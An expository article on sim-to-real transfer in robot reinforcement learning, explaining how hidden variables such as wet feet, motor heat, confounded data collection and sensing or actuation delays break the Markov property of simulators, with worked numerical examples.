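# Sim-to-real failure caused by hidden state: when a simulator is Markovian and the real environment is not

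## Simulators, hidden state and the Markov property

Sim-to-real transfer means developing a control policy in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical system. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the controller knows. For a legged robot, it is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. Simulation is attractive because falls do no damage and current simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. But every simulator leaves something out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the discrepancies, which range from links that bend under load to batteries that age. Some come from wrong parameter values and others from missing variables. A missing variable can make the real system's next move depend on its past, when in the simulator it depended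 only on the present.

### A robot on ground of unknown grip

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task such as getting a four-legged robot across a car park at walking pace without falling. It has five parts. The state s lists the variables that describe the robot at one moment, such as its joint angles and speeds and the tilt and velocity of its trunk. The action a is the set of joint commands. The transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ for each state and action, including how likely the trunk is to move forward and the foot to slide when the robot pushes off with its left hind leg. The reward r(s, a) scores each step, high for keeping the pace and very low for falling. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a fall 100 steps away counts a little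 over a third as much as a fall now. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the state. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, puts it this way: given the current state and action, the earlier history adds no information about the next state and reward. In symbols,

P(next state | current state, action, entire past) = P(next state | current state, action).

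Whether the Markov property holds depends on which variables the state includes. If the car park has the same grip everywhere at all times, friction is a constant inside the kernel, and the robot's posture and motion are enough for the property to hold. Suppose instead that there are puddles, and that the robot's rubber feet stay wet for a dozen steps after each one and slide more while wet. Two robots with the same posture and speed on the same dry asphalt then have different odds of slipping if only one of them has just walked through water. Wetness is a hidden state, which is a variable that affects what happens next but is absent from the observed state (the variables the controller receives at each step).

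Adding wetness to the list would restore the Markov property, and Lee recommends additions of this kind, with velocity, actuator temperature and the previous command as candidates. But the robot may have no sensor for wetness. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes this situation, the full state still follows a Markov kernel, but the controller receives only an observation that depends on the state. Aljalbout and colleagues note that when the sensors deliver the full state without noise, the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP. Simulators can easily meet this condition because software can read every variable in the program. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that the simulated observation is often identical to the simulated state, whereas real observations have information missing.

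The history is the sequence of observed states and actions up to now. A history-dependent policy may use all of the history or a summary of it. A memoryless policy uses only the current observed state, so it makes the same choice after any two histories that end in the same observed state.

### Measuring the loss

The sim-to-real gap puts a number on what goes wrong. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define it for a policy π as

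Gap(π) = value of the best policy on the real system − value of π on the real system.

If the best policy would earn 100 points in the real car park and the simulation-trained policy earns 70 there, the gap is 30, regardless of the trained policy's score in simulation. Da and colleagues define the gap differently, as a policy's simulated score minus its real score. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of that difference and call it the performance gap, to distinguish it from the "reality gap" between the two environments.

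These measures can disagree badly. Suppose the best possible score in reality is 100 points. A policy that moves the robot at half speed might score 50 in both the simulator and reality, so its score transfers perfectly even though the robot could have scored twice as much. Another policy might score 130 in a simulator that overestimates rewards and 98 in reality, a drop of 32 points even though the policy is nearly optimal. For hidden state, Chen and colleagues' definition is more useful because it counts the reward a policy loses by not taking better actions.

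This definition of the gap leaves open what the best policy may know. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, the real environment is itself an MDP with fixed physical parameters, and the benchmark is the optimal policy for those parameters, as if they were known from the first step. A policy that has to discover the parameters loses reward while doing so, and the gap includes that loss. A less demanding benchmark would be the best policy that has only the robot's real sensors. For the robot with wet feet, the difference between the two benchmarks is exactly how much a perfect moisture sensor would improve the best achievable performance.

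### Wrong numbers and missing variables

Suppose a simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 for asphalt, but the real value is 0.5. The simulator and reality then have the same state variables but different parameter values. This is parameter mismatch, which Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) call "parametric mismatch" in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*. They observe that most sim-to-real work assumes it, explicitly or implicitly. Fixing it is conceptually simple because it only requires finding the right parameter values. *QuadVerse* (2026) does this for a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. A language model supplies a rough friction value for each type of ground, then a search refines the coefficient for each slip-prone region by replaying real walks in the simulator.

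Missing-variable mismatch occurs when the real environment has a state variable that the simulator lacks. Deng and colleagues give the example of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, whose simulator treats it as a point with a position and a velocity in the plane. The real robot's state consists of 30 numbers, including its joint configuration. A NAO standing firmly and one still wobbling from a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity but need quite different commands.

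No choice of parameters can fix this, because no single slip rate is correct for both wet and dry feet. Suppose the walking robot slips on 5% of steps with dry feet and 40% with wet feet, and its feet are wet one step in five. A simulator without wetness, fitted to real data, will have a slip rate of 12%, which is wrong whether the feet are wet or dry. Even that average depends on the policy, since one that steered round the car park's puddles would generate data with a lower slip rate. Deng and colleagues make the general point that matching a Markov simulator to the data is an ill-defined goal, because several real states with different dynamics map to one simulator state. Motors pose the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *TAM* (2026), actuator mismatch may involve delay, saturation or hidden internal states that a small set of parameters describes poorly.

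The two kinds of mismatch can overlap. Yao, Chang and Chen (2026), in *World Translation*, separate hidden variables that change over time from fixed characteristics of the simulator or the real system. Friction that never changes is a fixed characteristic, and an engineer can measure it once. If friction differs from one car park to the next and the policy does not know its value, it acts as a hidden state, even though it is constant within a walk. Domain randomization, which trains a policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, treats friction this way.

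### Two questions about any variable

For any variable that matters to the task, a designer can ask whether the simulator includes it and whether the real sensors report it.

| | Real sensors report it | Real sensors do not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator includes it** | Joint angles and speeds | Ground friction, contact forces |
| **Simulator omits it** | Motor temperature (in most simulators) | Wetness of the feet, wear in the gears |

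Joint angles and speeds are an easy case because the policy receives them both in training and on the robot. The main risk is a mismatch in values, since a real motor may be weaker than the simulated one, or a real reading noisier. Better measurement and a more accurate motor model both help.

Ground friction is usually present in the simulator but absent from the robot's sensor readings. Roboticists call such variables privileged information. For instance, in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), Qian, Wan and colleagues vary friction between 0.2 and 1.25 during training but do not include it in the policy's inputs. Privileged information can still be used to train a policy that never receives it directly. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a teacher policy receives the privileged variables in compressed form, and a student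 policy is trained to reproduce that compressed description from a recent stretch of readings from the robot's own body sensors. The method works to the extent that those readings reveal the privileged information. Lee warns that if the teacher relies on a fact that the observation history does not reveal, exact imitation may be impossible, and the student then needs a cautious response or an extra sensor.

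Motor temperature is the reverse case. The Go2 reports the temperature of all twelve leg motors and shuts down when any of them passes about 86 °C, but a typical training simulator does not model heat. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) tested a robot carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s. Under a policy trained without a thermal model, it shut down after 19 minutes. They then fitted a thermal model to two long recordings of one robot and used it in training to penalize the temperatures at which the motors would eventually settle. With the resulting policy, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty. Qian and colleagues worked with another quadruped, the Unitree A1. They added a thermal model to the simulator and gave the policy the measured temperatures, which extended a walk with a 3 kg load from about 7 minutes to more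 than 26.

Both comparisons change the reward along with the model, so they show the effect of ignoring heat altogether but do not isolate the effect of lacking memory. Still, they show that the simulator has to include heat. A policy with perfect memory, trained in a simulator without heat, would do no better, because nothing in its training would connect hard work with a shutdown twenty minutes later. Giving that policy a thermometer reading would not help either, since the reading would have no counterpart in training. The policy may not need a temperature reading even when the simulator includes heat, since the one that walked for 174 minutes receives none.

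The hardest variables to handle are those missing from both the real robot's observations and the simulator. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as latent variables "neither observed in the real system nor captured by the simulator", and conclude that a designer who expects them cannot treat the real environment as Markovian. The wet feet are an example, and so are gear wear and battery condition on many robots. Aljalbout and colleagues note that battery voltage depends on load, cell temperature and age in a way that simulators rarely model. Yao and colleagues give the example of a payload that exists in reality but not in simulation, and concede that their method cannot recover it from the simulator.

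The two remedies just described both fail here, because a teacher cannot receive a variable that the simulator does not contain, and an engineer cannot fit a model to readings that nobody takes. The designer may not even know that the variable exists. But it still affects the observed motion. Wet feet, for example, slip more often, and the joint sensors register the slips. A controller can try to infer the hidden variable from such effects, or it can choose actions that work tolerably whatever the variable's value. Sometimes a designer can also move the variable. A moisture sensor on each foot would move wetness one column to the left, and a model of how feet pick up water and dry out would move it one row up.

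### Why theory favours memoryless policies

Given all this, it may seem odd that anyone would build a controller that ignores the past. The reason is a theorem. Let V(s) be the most that any policy can earn from state s onward. In an MDP, V satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The past appears nowhere on the right-hand side. The reward depends on s and a, the odds of each s′ depend on s and a, and the most that a policy can earn afterwards depends on s′. Two robots that reach s by different routes therefore face the same maximization, and an action that is best for one is best for the other. Pick one such action for every state, and the result is a memoryless policy that no history-dependent policy can beat. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the textbook form: every MDP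 has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and memoryless. If the task ends at a fixed time, the best action may also depend on how many steps are left, though still not on the route.

The theorem shows that memory is unnecessary for optimal behavior, but it does not show that memory is useless or harmful. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some history-dependent policies may also be optimal. Policies that use only the current state are still very attractive in practice, because there are far fewer of them to search than policies that use the full history, and because much of reinforcement learning relies on solving the Bellman equation or approximating its solution.

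With wet feet, the argument fails at its first step because the observed posture no longer determines the odds of the next posture. The term P(s′ | s, a), with posture in the place of s, therefore has no single correct value. A long stride may be best on dry feet and a short one on wet feet, but posture alone does not show whether the feet are wet. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) states that an MDP has a single stationary policy (one fixed rule for all times) that is best from every state, while a partially observed process in general has no such policy. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) notes that searching among stationary policies is enough under the Markov assumption, but without it, history-dependent policies may achieve higher reward. If the short stride were best on both wet and dry feet, for example, being unable to observe the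 wetness would not reduce the reward.

A designer can always restore the Markov property by defining the state as the entire history, but this state grows with every step (*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026). A more compact substitute is the belief, the probability distribution over the hidden state given the history. In practice, engineers often give the policy a short window of recent readings, which Lee describes as an approximate state that is not guaranteed to be Markov.

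Training in the simulator does not reveal that the policy will need memory. The simulator is an MDP, so the theorem holds there, and a memoryless policy that receives the whole simulated state can be optimal. A network with memory would get no more reward by using it. The robot can therefore score perfectly in simulation with a policy that ignores its last few slips, even though in the real car park those slips are the only evidence it has about its feet.

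## How a hidden variable makes the present depend on the past

In the car park, posture and wetness together follow a Markov kernel, but posture alone does not. A short derivation shows where the dependence on the past comes from.

### Averaging over what the sensors miss

Let s be the current observed state, z the hidden state, a the action, s′ the next observed state and h the whole history up to and including s. The controller does not know z, so its prediction of s′ has to average over the possible values of z:

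P(s′ | h, a) = Σ P(s′ | h, a, z) · P(z | h, a),

where the sum runs over all values of z. Two simplifications follow. Since s and z together are Markov, the first factor needs only the present, and P(s′ | h, a, z) becomes P(s′ | s, a, z). And if the controller picks its action from the history alone, the action carries no extra information about z, so P(z | h, a) becomes P(z | h). This is the belief, written b(z | h). The result is

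P(s′ | h, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, z) · b(z | h).

The history appears only in the belief. Two histories that end in the same s can leave different beliefs, and then they give different odds for s′. Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in z′ = Σ b(z | h) · P(s′, z′ | s, a, z) / P(s′ | h, a).

With no other evidence, the probability that the robot's feet are wet is 20%. Its chance of slipping is 12%, the weighted average of 5% with dry feet and 40% with wet feet. Suppose the robot slips once and recovers its posture, and that wetness does not change over these few steps. The probability of wet feet is now 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.12, or 67%, and the chance of another slip is 28%. After two slips in a row, the probability of wet feet is 94% and the chance of a third slip is 38%. After one clean step instead, the probability of wet feet drops to 14% and the chance of a slip to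 10%. The chance of a slip differs between these histories even if the robot is in exactly the same posture and about to make exactly the same move.

The second simplification can also fail. If a human operator sees a puddle and shortens the robot's stride, the short stride is evidence that the robot's feet are wet. This matters little when the robot runs its own policy, but it matters a lot when an engineer fits a simulator to data from the operator's runs.

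### Why the hidden variable has to persist

Suppose instead that water splashed onto the feet at random before each step, with probability one fifth, and dried completely before the next. Wetness would still be hidden and would cause just as many slips. But a slip would not help predict the next step, because the probability that the feet were wet would be 20% after every history. The chance of a slip would always be 12%, so the observed process would be Markovian and a simulator with a 12% slip rate would be exactly right. A hidden variable that is redrawn independently at every step adds noise but does not make the present depend on the past.

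The exact condition is a little weaker than independent redrawing. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, call a hidden variable memoryless if, given the current observed state, it is independent of the previous observed state, hidden state and action. They prove that the observed process is then an MDP for any policy that uses only the observed state, with the kernel

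P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, z) · P(z | s).

The weights P(z | s) depend only on the present state. The hidden variable may stay the same for long periods, as long as the observed state accounts for this. For instance, if water covers the whole lower half of the car park and none of the upper half, the robot's feet may stay wet for minutes, but a robot that observes its position learns nothing more from its past slips.

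*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives an accident during treatment as an example of a memoryless hidden variable, and an unrecorded genetic condition as an example of one that stays fixed for the whole episode. Bruns-Smith and Zhou discuss a patient's frailty, which counts as memoryless only if the recorded state includes good enough proxies for it, such as age, other illnesses and recent laboratory results. They doubt that medical records ever contain good enough proxies for socioeconomic status.

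Some hidden variables depend only on the recent past. For example, an unrecorded side effect may depend only on the last treatment and the patient's condition at the time. Adding that treatment and condition to the state then restores the Markov property. Bruns-Smith and Zhou generalize this to any fixed number k of past steps. If the robot had a camera that recorded every puddle it stepped in, the last dozen steps would be enough to determine whether its feet were wet. Without the camera, the only evidence is slips, and a robot can walk on wet feet for several steps without slipping, so no fixed number of past steps is guaranteed to be enough.

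Conversely, if the observed data are Markovian, then any hidden variable that influenced the data collector's actions must be memoryless, provided that every action and transition has some chance of occurring and that separate dependences do not cancel exactly. Such cancellation is possible because two different beliefs can give the same belief-weighted average, but it takes a coincidence.

### The two-action example

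The full problem can appear in a system much smaller than a walking robot. Wang and colleagues describe one with three states: an initial state I, a good state G and a bad state B. In I, the controller chooses between two actions, a₁ and a₂. One leads to G, which gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to B, which gives a reward of −1. The system then returns to I, which gives no reward, and the controller chooses again.

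A hidden setting determines which action is the good one. In setting 1, a₁ leads to G and a₂ leads to B. In setting 2, the outcomes are swapped. The setting is like the wiring of a motor whose two leads a technician may have reversed, so that the command "close the gripper" opens it. Wang and colleagues let an adversary pick the setting. Here a fair coin flip determines it before the first step, and it stays fixed for the whole run.

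Before the first attempt, the belief in setting 1 is one half, so a₁ leads to G with probability 0.5. After one attempt, the controller can be certain of the setting. If a₁ led to G, the setting is 1 and a₁ will always lead to G. If a₁ led to B, it will always lead to B. The observed state is I and the action is a₁ each time, but the probability of reaching G is 0.5, 1 or 0 depending on the history, which violates the Markov property as severely as possible.

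If the coin were tossed again at every return to I, the probability would be 0.5 on every attempt, and knowing the past would not help. The two versions have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in whether the setting persists.

### What a fitted simulator contains

To build a Markov simulator of this system, an engineer has to estimate the probability that a₁ leads from I to G, and the same probability for a₂. The obvious method is to calculate the fraction of each action's recorded uses that ended in G, but that fraction depends on where the records came from.

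| Source of the data | a₁ leads to G | a₂ leads to G |
|---|---|---|
| One machine in setting 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One machine in setting 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Many machines, half in each setting, random actions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same machines, operator who knows the setting and is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first two simulators are deterministic, and each is based on data from one machine. Each one's predictions are always correct for machines with the same wiring and always reversed for the others. Testing a simulator on fresh data from the same machine would not expose the problem, because every prediction would be correct. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes the same structure in a robot that walks on snow and on dry ground. The robot may receive the same state on both surfaces, but the transitions differ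 because of friction. Each environment alone can be an MDP, and the hidden state appears only when one policy has to deal with both.

More data from the same machine would not help either, because a thousand attempts on it all depend on the same toss of the coin. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) makes the general point that when a learner collects data online and sees only a simplified version of the state, the samples are not necessarily independent. The usual guarantee that a fitted model approaches the truth as the sample grows relies on independence.

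**Random actions on many machines.** The third simulator gives the correct chance of success, 0.5, for the first attempt on a machine whose wiring is unknown, but its predictions for later attempts are wrong. In the simulator, the chance that a₁ leads to G ten times in a row is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. On a real machine it is one in two, because a₁ either always works or never does. The 0.5 also depends on the mix of machines. If 70% of them were in setting 1, random actions would give 0.7 for a₁ and 0.3 for a₂.

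The last row describes an informed operator, who usually picks the action that works in the current setting. Take 1,000 attempts, 500 in each setting. In setting 1 the operator picks a₁ 450 times, and all 450 end in G. In setting 2 the operator picks a₁ by mistake 50 times, and all 50 end in B. The records therefore contain 500 uses of a₁, of which 450 succeeded, and the same holds for a₂. The fitted simulator gives both actions a 90% success rate, but 90% is how often the operator chose the right action for the setting. The rate is wrong for each setting, since a₂ always fails in setting 1 and a₁ always fails in setting 2. It is also wrong on average, because someone who does not know the setting will succeed half the time with either action.

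Data from an operator who was right 60% of the time would have given 0.6 for both actions, and data from one who confused the two settings and was wrong 90% of the time would have given 0.1. The fitted kernel depends on who collected the data, even though the machines are the same in every case.

### Confounded logs

In statistics, this problem is called confounding, which occurs when a variable missing from the records influences both the action and the outcome. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) studies it in data sets collected by a policy that could see the hidden state, and gives precision medicine and autonomous driving as motivating examples. If a doctor gives aggressive treatment mainly to patients who look frail but doesn't record their frailty, the treatment will seem harmful in the records.

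Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write the fitted kernel as

fitted P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, z) · P(z | s, a).

This kernel differs from the one for a memoryless variable in its weights, which are P(z | s, a) instead of P(z | s). By Bayes' rule, P(z | s, a) is proportional to P(z | s) times the probability that the data collector chooses a in s when the hidden state is z. If the collector ignores z, this extra factor is the same for every z and cancels. Otherwise, the simulator depends on the collector's policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that planning with the Bellman equation requires the probabilities that result when someone sets the action independently of the hidden variable, which differ from those in confounded logs.

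For a robot, the error can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose that a robot taking a long stride slips on 5% of dry steps and 40% of wet ones, and that a human operator who can see the puddles chooses this stride on 90% of dry steps but only 10% of wet ones. In 1,000 steps, 800 are dry, and the robot takes 720 of those with a long stride and slips 36 times. It takes 20 of the 200 wet steps with a long stride and slips 8 times. The fitted slip rate for the long stride is therefore 44 out of 740, or about 6%. A policy that cannot detect wetness and always uses the long stride would slip on 12% of steps, about twice the fitted rate.

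The informed operator can be the agent itself. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent can confound its own data if it acts on information that its model leaves out. In the paper's example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, -0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. The agent sees which bear it has met, and has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, but its model predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone. In the data, visiting the forest and hugging is nearly always followed by a reward of 1, so the model predicts a value close to 1. The true average reward for hugging every bear is 0.25.

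The error leads to a bad decision. The agent should stay at home if doing so earns a reward of 0.6, because even the best behavior in the forest earns only 0.5 on average. But a planner that uses the fitted model goes to the forest. The same thing could happen in robotics if a robot walked under a policy that used its camera, and an engineer then fitted a simulator to the joint readings alone.

### What more data can and cannot repair

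If the logs had recorded the hidden variable, the correction would be easy. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, for memoryless variables, it is enough to weight each record by the collector's overall probability of choosing the action, divided by the probability of choosing it given the hidden variable. In the two-action example, with a new coin toss before every attempt, the operator chooses a₁ half the time overall, 90% of the time in setting 1 and 10% in setting 2. Each of the 450 successes with a₁ gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, and each of the 50 failures gets a weight of 0.5/0.1. Each group then has a total weight of 250, so the corrected probability of success with a₁ is 0.5, the true value.

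But the weights depend on the variable missing from the logs. An analyst can still assume a limit on the operator's knowledge and calculate a range. Bruns-Smith and Zhou limit how far the hidden variable can change the odds of choosing an action. In the example, it changes the odds of choosing a₁ from 1:1 to 9:1 or 1:9. An analyst who allowed for a factor of nine would conclude from the confounded logs that a₁ succeeds between 50% and 94% of the time. The true value lies at the edge of that range, so an analyst who assumed a smaller factor would have missed it. The analyst cannot determine the right factor from the data and has to argue for it on other grounds.

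Kausik and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes this uncertainty. They construct two systems, each with its own data collector, that produce statistically identical logs. With one choice of numbers in their construction, an action would succeed at 90% of steps in the first system, but the collector picks it disproportionately at steps where it fails, so 1,000 steps contain 90 successes and 90 failures. In the second system, the action would succeed at only 10% of steps, but the collector favors those steps, and the counts are the same. Any method fitted to either log will estimate a 50% success rate for the action. A policy that always chose it would succeed about 90 times in 100 steps in the first system and 10 times in the second.

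The hidden variable in this construction is redrawn at every step, so the observed process is Markovian and the difficulty comes entirely from the collector. Kausik and colleagues also study the opposite case, where the variable persists but the collector ignores it. They prove a result about fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that estimates a policy's value by working backwards through the data one step at a time. In their example, the policy's true value grows in proportion to the episode's length, but the estimate grows at most logarithmically with length, even with unlimited data. Collecting data with random actions therefore removes the confounding but not the error of the third simulator in the table, which was correct for one attempt but not for ten.

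Venkatesh and Malikopoulos observed this pattern in a simulated intensive care unit with both problems at once. Each patient has a fixed risk profile, high or low, that the doctor sees but the records omit. A model fitted directly to the records predicted the next hour well, but its errors accumulated quickly over the nine-hour episode. A corrected model was more accurate from the second hour onward, though the policy learned with the correction scored only about 1.4% higher.

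Their correction uses past observations as indirect evidence about the hidden variable, and they note that it cannot work if the variable is redrawn independently at each step. The variable's persistence destroys the Markov property but also makes the variable recoverable. For example, when the two-action logs are split into single attempts, both actions have a success rate of 0.9, but when the runs are kept whole, the two settings are visible as two groups of runs, one in which a₁ always works and one in which it never does. Kausik and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for variables that stay fixed throughout an episode, which clusters the runs and evaluates the policy separately in each cluster. Its guarantee requires long runs and hidden values that produce visibly different transitions in states that the runs visit often enough.

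The other way to remove the bias is to experiment. Rezende and colleagues point out that the bias disappears if the agent collecting the data chooses its actions without regard to the information the model lacks. They add that this scales poorly, because an agent that ignores this information needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states. It would also require a legged robot to deliberately take long strides through puddles. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) proposes a compromise that combines existing logs with the learner's own experiments, and proves the method correct even when the logged policy relied on hidden information.

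### Simplified states

The same analysis covers simulators that deliberately simplify the state, such as one that treats the NAO humanoid as a moving point. Deng and colleagues note that when each step of a real run is reduced to this simplified state, the previous state and action generally still help to predict the next state, even when the current state and action are known. The discarded variables play the role of z, and they persist because a robot that is off balance now will probably still be off balance a fraction of a second later. When Deng and colleagues sent the same velocity commands to the simulator and the physical NAO, the simulated point followed them perfectly, but the robot strayed well off course.

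The fitted simulator also depends on which controller collected the data. How often a NAO robot at a given position and velocity is off balance depends on how it got there, and a controller that turns sharply will put it off balance more often than one that turns gently. Two engineers could fit the same simplified simulator to the same robot, each using data from a different controller, and obtain different transition kernels. This can happen even if neither controller uses information that the simulator lacks. For this reason, Deng and colleagues make their corrections to the simulator depend on the history as well as the current simplified state.

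## Which hidden variables real systems contain, and how to detect them

Past observations help identify a hidden variable only while it holds its value, so the amount of history worth keeping depends on how long that value lasts. In robots, hidden variables can hold their values for anywhere from a few milliseconds to the life of the machine.

### From payloads to bending links

Payload and ground friction usually stay constant within a run, so every step gives evidence about the same unknown values, and the oldest reading is as useful as the newest. If the readings have independent errors, the error of an average over n steps is proportional to 1/√n, so 100 steps give an estimate ten times as accurate as one step.

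Temperature, wear and battery charge all drift, so old readings become less informative. Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear alters stiffness and backlash (the play between gear teeth), and that a drop in battery voltage immediately lowers the maximum torque a joint can produce. Suppose a motor's strength is measured at each step with a random error of 1 unit and drifts by a random 0.01 units per step. The best estimate is a weighted average of the readings, with weights that fade over about 100 steps, and its error is about 0.1 units. A much shorter window would leave too much noise, and a much longer one would include readings from when the motor was noticeably different. The consequences of drift can take far longer to appear. At 50 decisions per second, the Go2 that shut down after carrying 5 kg for 19 minutes would have made 57,000 decisions, while a 100-step window covers two seconds.

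Elastic deflection, contact and commands in transit change within a fraction of a second. Links bend and vibrate under load, and a foot can alternate between sticking, slipping and leaving the ground. Motor controllers add memory through filters and rate limits, which manufacturers often keep inaccessible. In *DiAReL*, Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for a KUKA industrial arm and represented its limited motors by a filter that smooths the commands, with a cutoff frequency between 0.2 and 2 Hz. Such a filter has a time constant between 0.08 and 0.8 seconds, so at the arm's 50 decisions per second, a command keeps affecting the motion for roughly 4 to 40 steps.

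### Commands in transit

Delay is the easiest of these to analyse because we know exactly what information is missing. Suppose sensor readings take k steps to arrive. At time t the controller receives the state s(t−k), but its new action a(t) is applied in state s(t). The next reading, s(t−k+1), depends on s(t−k) and on a(t−k), which the controller chose k steps ago. The current reading does not include that action, so the observed state is not Markovian.

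The remedy is to add the last k actions to the state:

x(t) = [ s(t−k), a(t−k), …, a(t−1) ].

The state x(t), which contains the delayed reading s(t−k) and the k actions from a(t−k) to a(t−1), is Markovian because x(t) and a(t) are enough to construct x(t+1). The new reading follows the ordinary kernel P(s(t−k+1) | s(t−k), a(t−k)), and both of its inputs are in x(t). The other k−1 actions move up one place, and a(t) is added at the end. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that any older state or action would be redundant. Delays in carrying out actions have an equivalent effect, and the two kinds of delay add up. With two steps of sensing delay and three of action delay, the state needs the last five actions.

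When readings are delayed, a controller that ignores its recent moves can repeatedly overshoot its target. For example, a cart starts at position 0 on a line and should stop at position 3. At each step it can move one unit left or right or stay put, but its readings are two steps old. A memoryless rule moves the cart right when the reading is below 3, moves it left when the reading is above 3, and keeps it still when the reading is exactly 3. By the time the reading is 3, the cart is at 5. The rule also reverses the cart too late on the way back, so it swings between 1 and 5 forever. A controller that adds its last two moves to the reading can work out the true position and stop the cart at 3 on the first pass.

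Learning algorithms fail in the same situation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) delayed actions by one step in the simplest of their simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, performed almost at random when it received only the readings, but it learned the task when it also received the recent actions.

Adding past commands to the observation makes the input larger. To allow for delays of up to 0.3 seconds, Malmir and colleagues added 15 past commands for each of two joints, which increased the observation from five numbers to 35. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, note that learning directly on such enlarged states is hard in practice, so researchers have developed specialized algorithms.

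Delay is also one of the few missing variables that an engineer can add to a simulator without new physics, by using a queue of pending messages. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust learning algorithms, includes delayed observations, delayed actions and an irregular control period, in which the robot holds a command for longer than intended. On a real robot, the reward often arrives as late as the observation, but a simulator can deliver it immediately. Malmir and colleagues found that training with immediate rewards led to higher returns.

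### When the delay varies

If the sensing delay varies, the controller has to know how old each reading is to tell which of its actions the reading already reflects. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) handles random sensing delays by defining the state as the latest usable reading plus every action since then, up to a known maximum. Ramstedt and colleagues keep a fixed number of past actions, enough to cover the longest delay, and add the delays to the state, using timestamps on the messages to obtain them.

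The longest delay can be impractically long. When Ramstedt and colleagues recorded WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot, they found outliers of up to a second, or 50 of their 20-millisecond steps. But when a message took more than 80 milliseconds, a newer one had almost always arrived before it. They treated longer delays as 80 milliseconds, with no visible loss of performance.

Timestamps show how old a reading is, but the delay of a command is unknown when the controller sends it. Wikman and colleagues show that this makes the problem partially observable, because the controller has a record of every command it has sent but no information about which ones are still in transit or when they will take effect. A common solution is to hold every command until the worst-case delay has passed. The delay is then constant and the last k actions are again enough, but if one command in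 twenty takes ten steps and the rest take one, all of them will take ten.

Wikman and colleagues instead have the controller send a table of commands, with one row for each possible arrival time. A buffer on the robot uses the row that matches the actual delay and later reports that delay to the controller. In simulated locomotion tasks, including some with recorded WiFi delays, this method earned a higher average return than the best existing methods on all but one benchmark. It works especially well when delays are correlated over time, as the recorded ones were. A congested network stays congested for a while, so congestion is itself a hidden variable, and one slow message is evidence that the next will be slow too.

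Tests on physical robots suggest that moderate variation in delay is manageable when the designer has planned for it. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a policy trained in simulation controlled a real Franka Panda arm under random delays of 90 to 290 milliseconds, without further training. Its tracking errors were larger than in simulation but stayed bounded. The test was favourable because the simulator used the manufacturer's calibrated model of the arm, which left few sources of error apart from the delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) addresses the delay that arises while a large neural network computes its actions. Delays that fluctuated and occasionally spiked caused only one or two extra failures in ten trials, mostly because the robot paused and ran out of time. The controller acted 15 times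 per second, so a delay had to change by more than 67 milliseconds to shift an action by a full step. At 500 actions per second, a change of about 2 milliseconds would be enough.

### Hidden intentions and rivals with memory

People are also part of some environments, and what they want is rarely in the observed state. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Sim2Rec*, studied a system that recommends tasks to DiDi's ride-hailing drivers. Its simulator, a neural network fitted to logs, predicts how a driver will respond. Two drivers with the same profile and recent record may still respond differently because they have different habits or work in cities with very different numbers of passengers. The system infers a driver's habits from that driver's interactions over time. It infers the city's influence by pooling data from many drivers, because one driver's history is too little to separate the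 two influences. Robots rarely have this option, but a fleet of them in the same car park could pool data on their slips.

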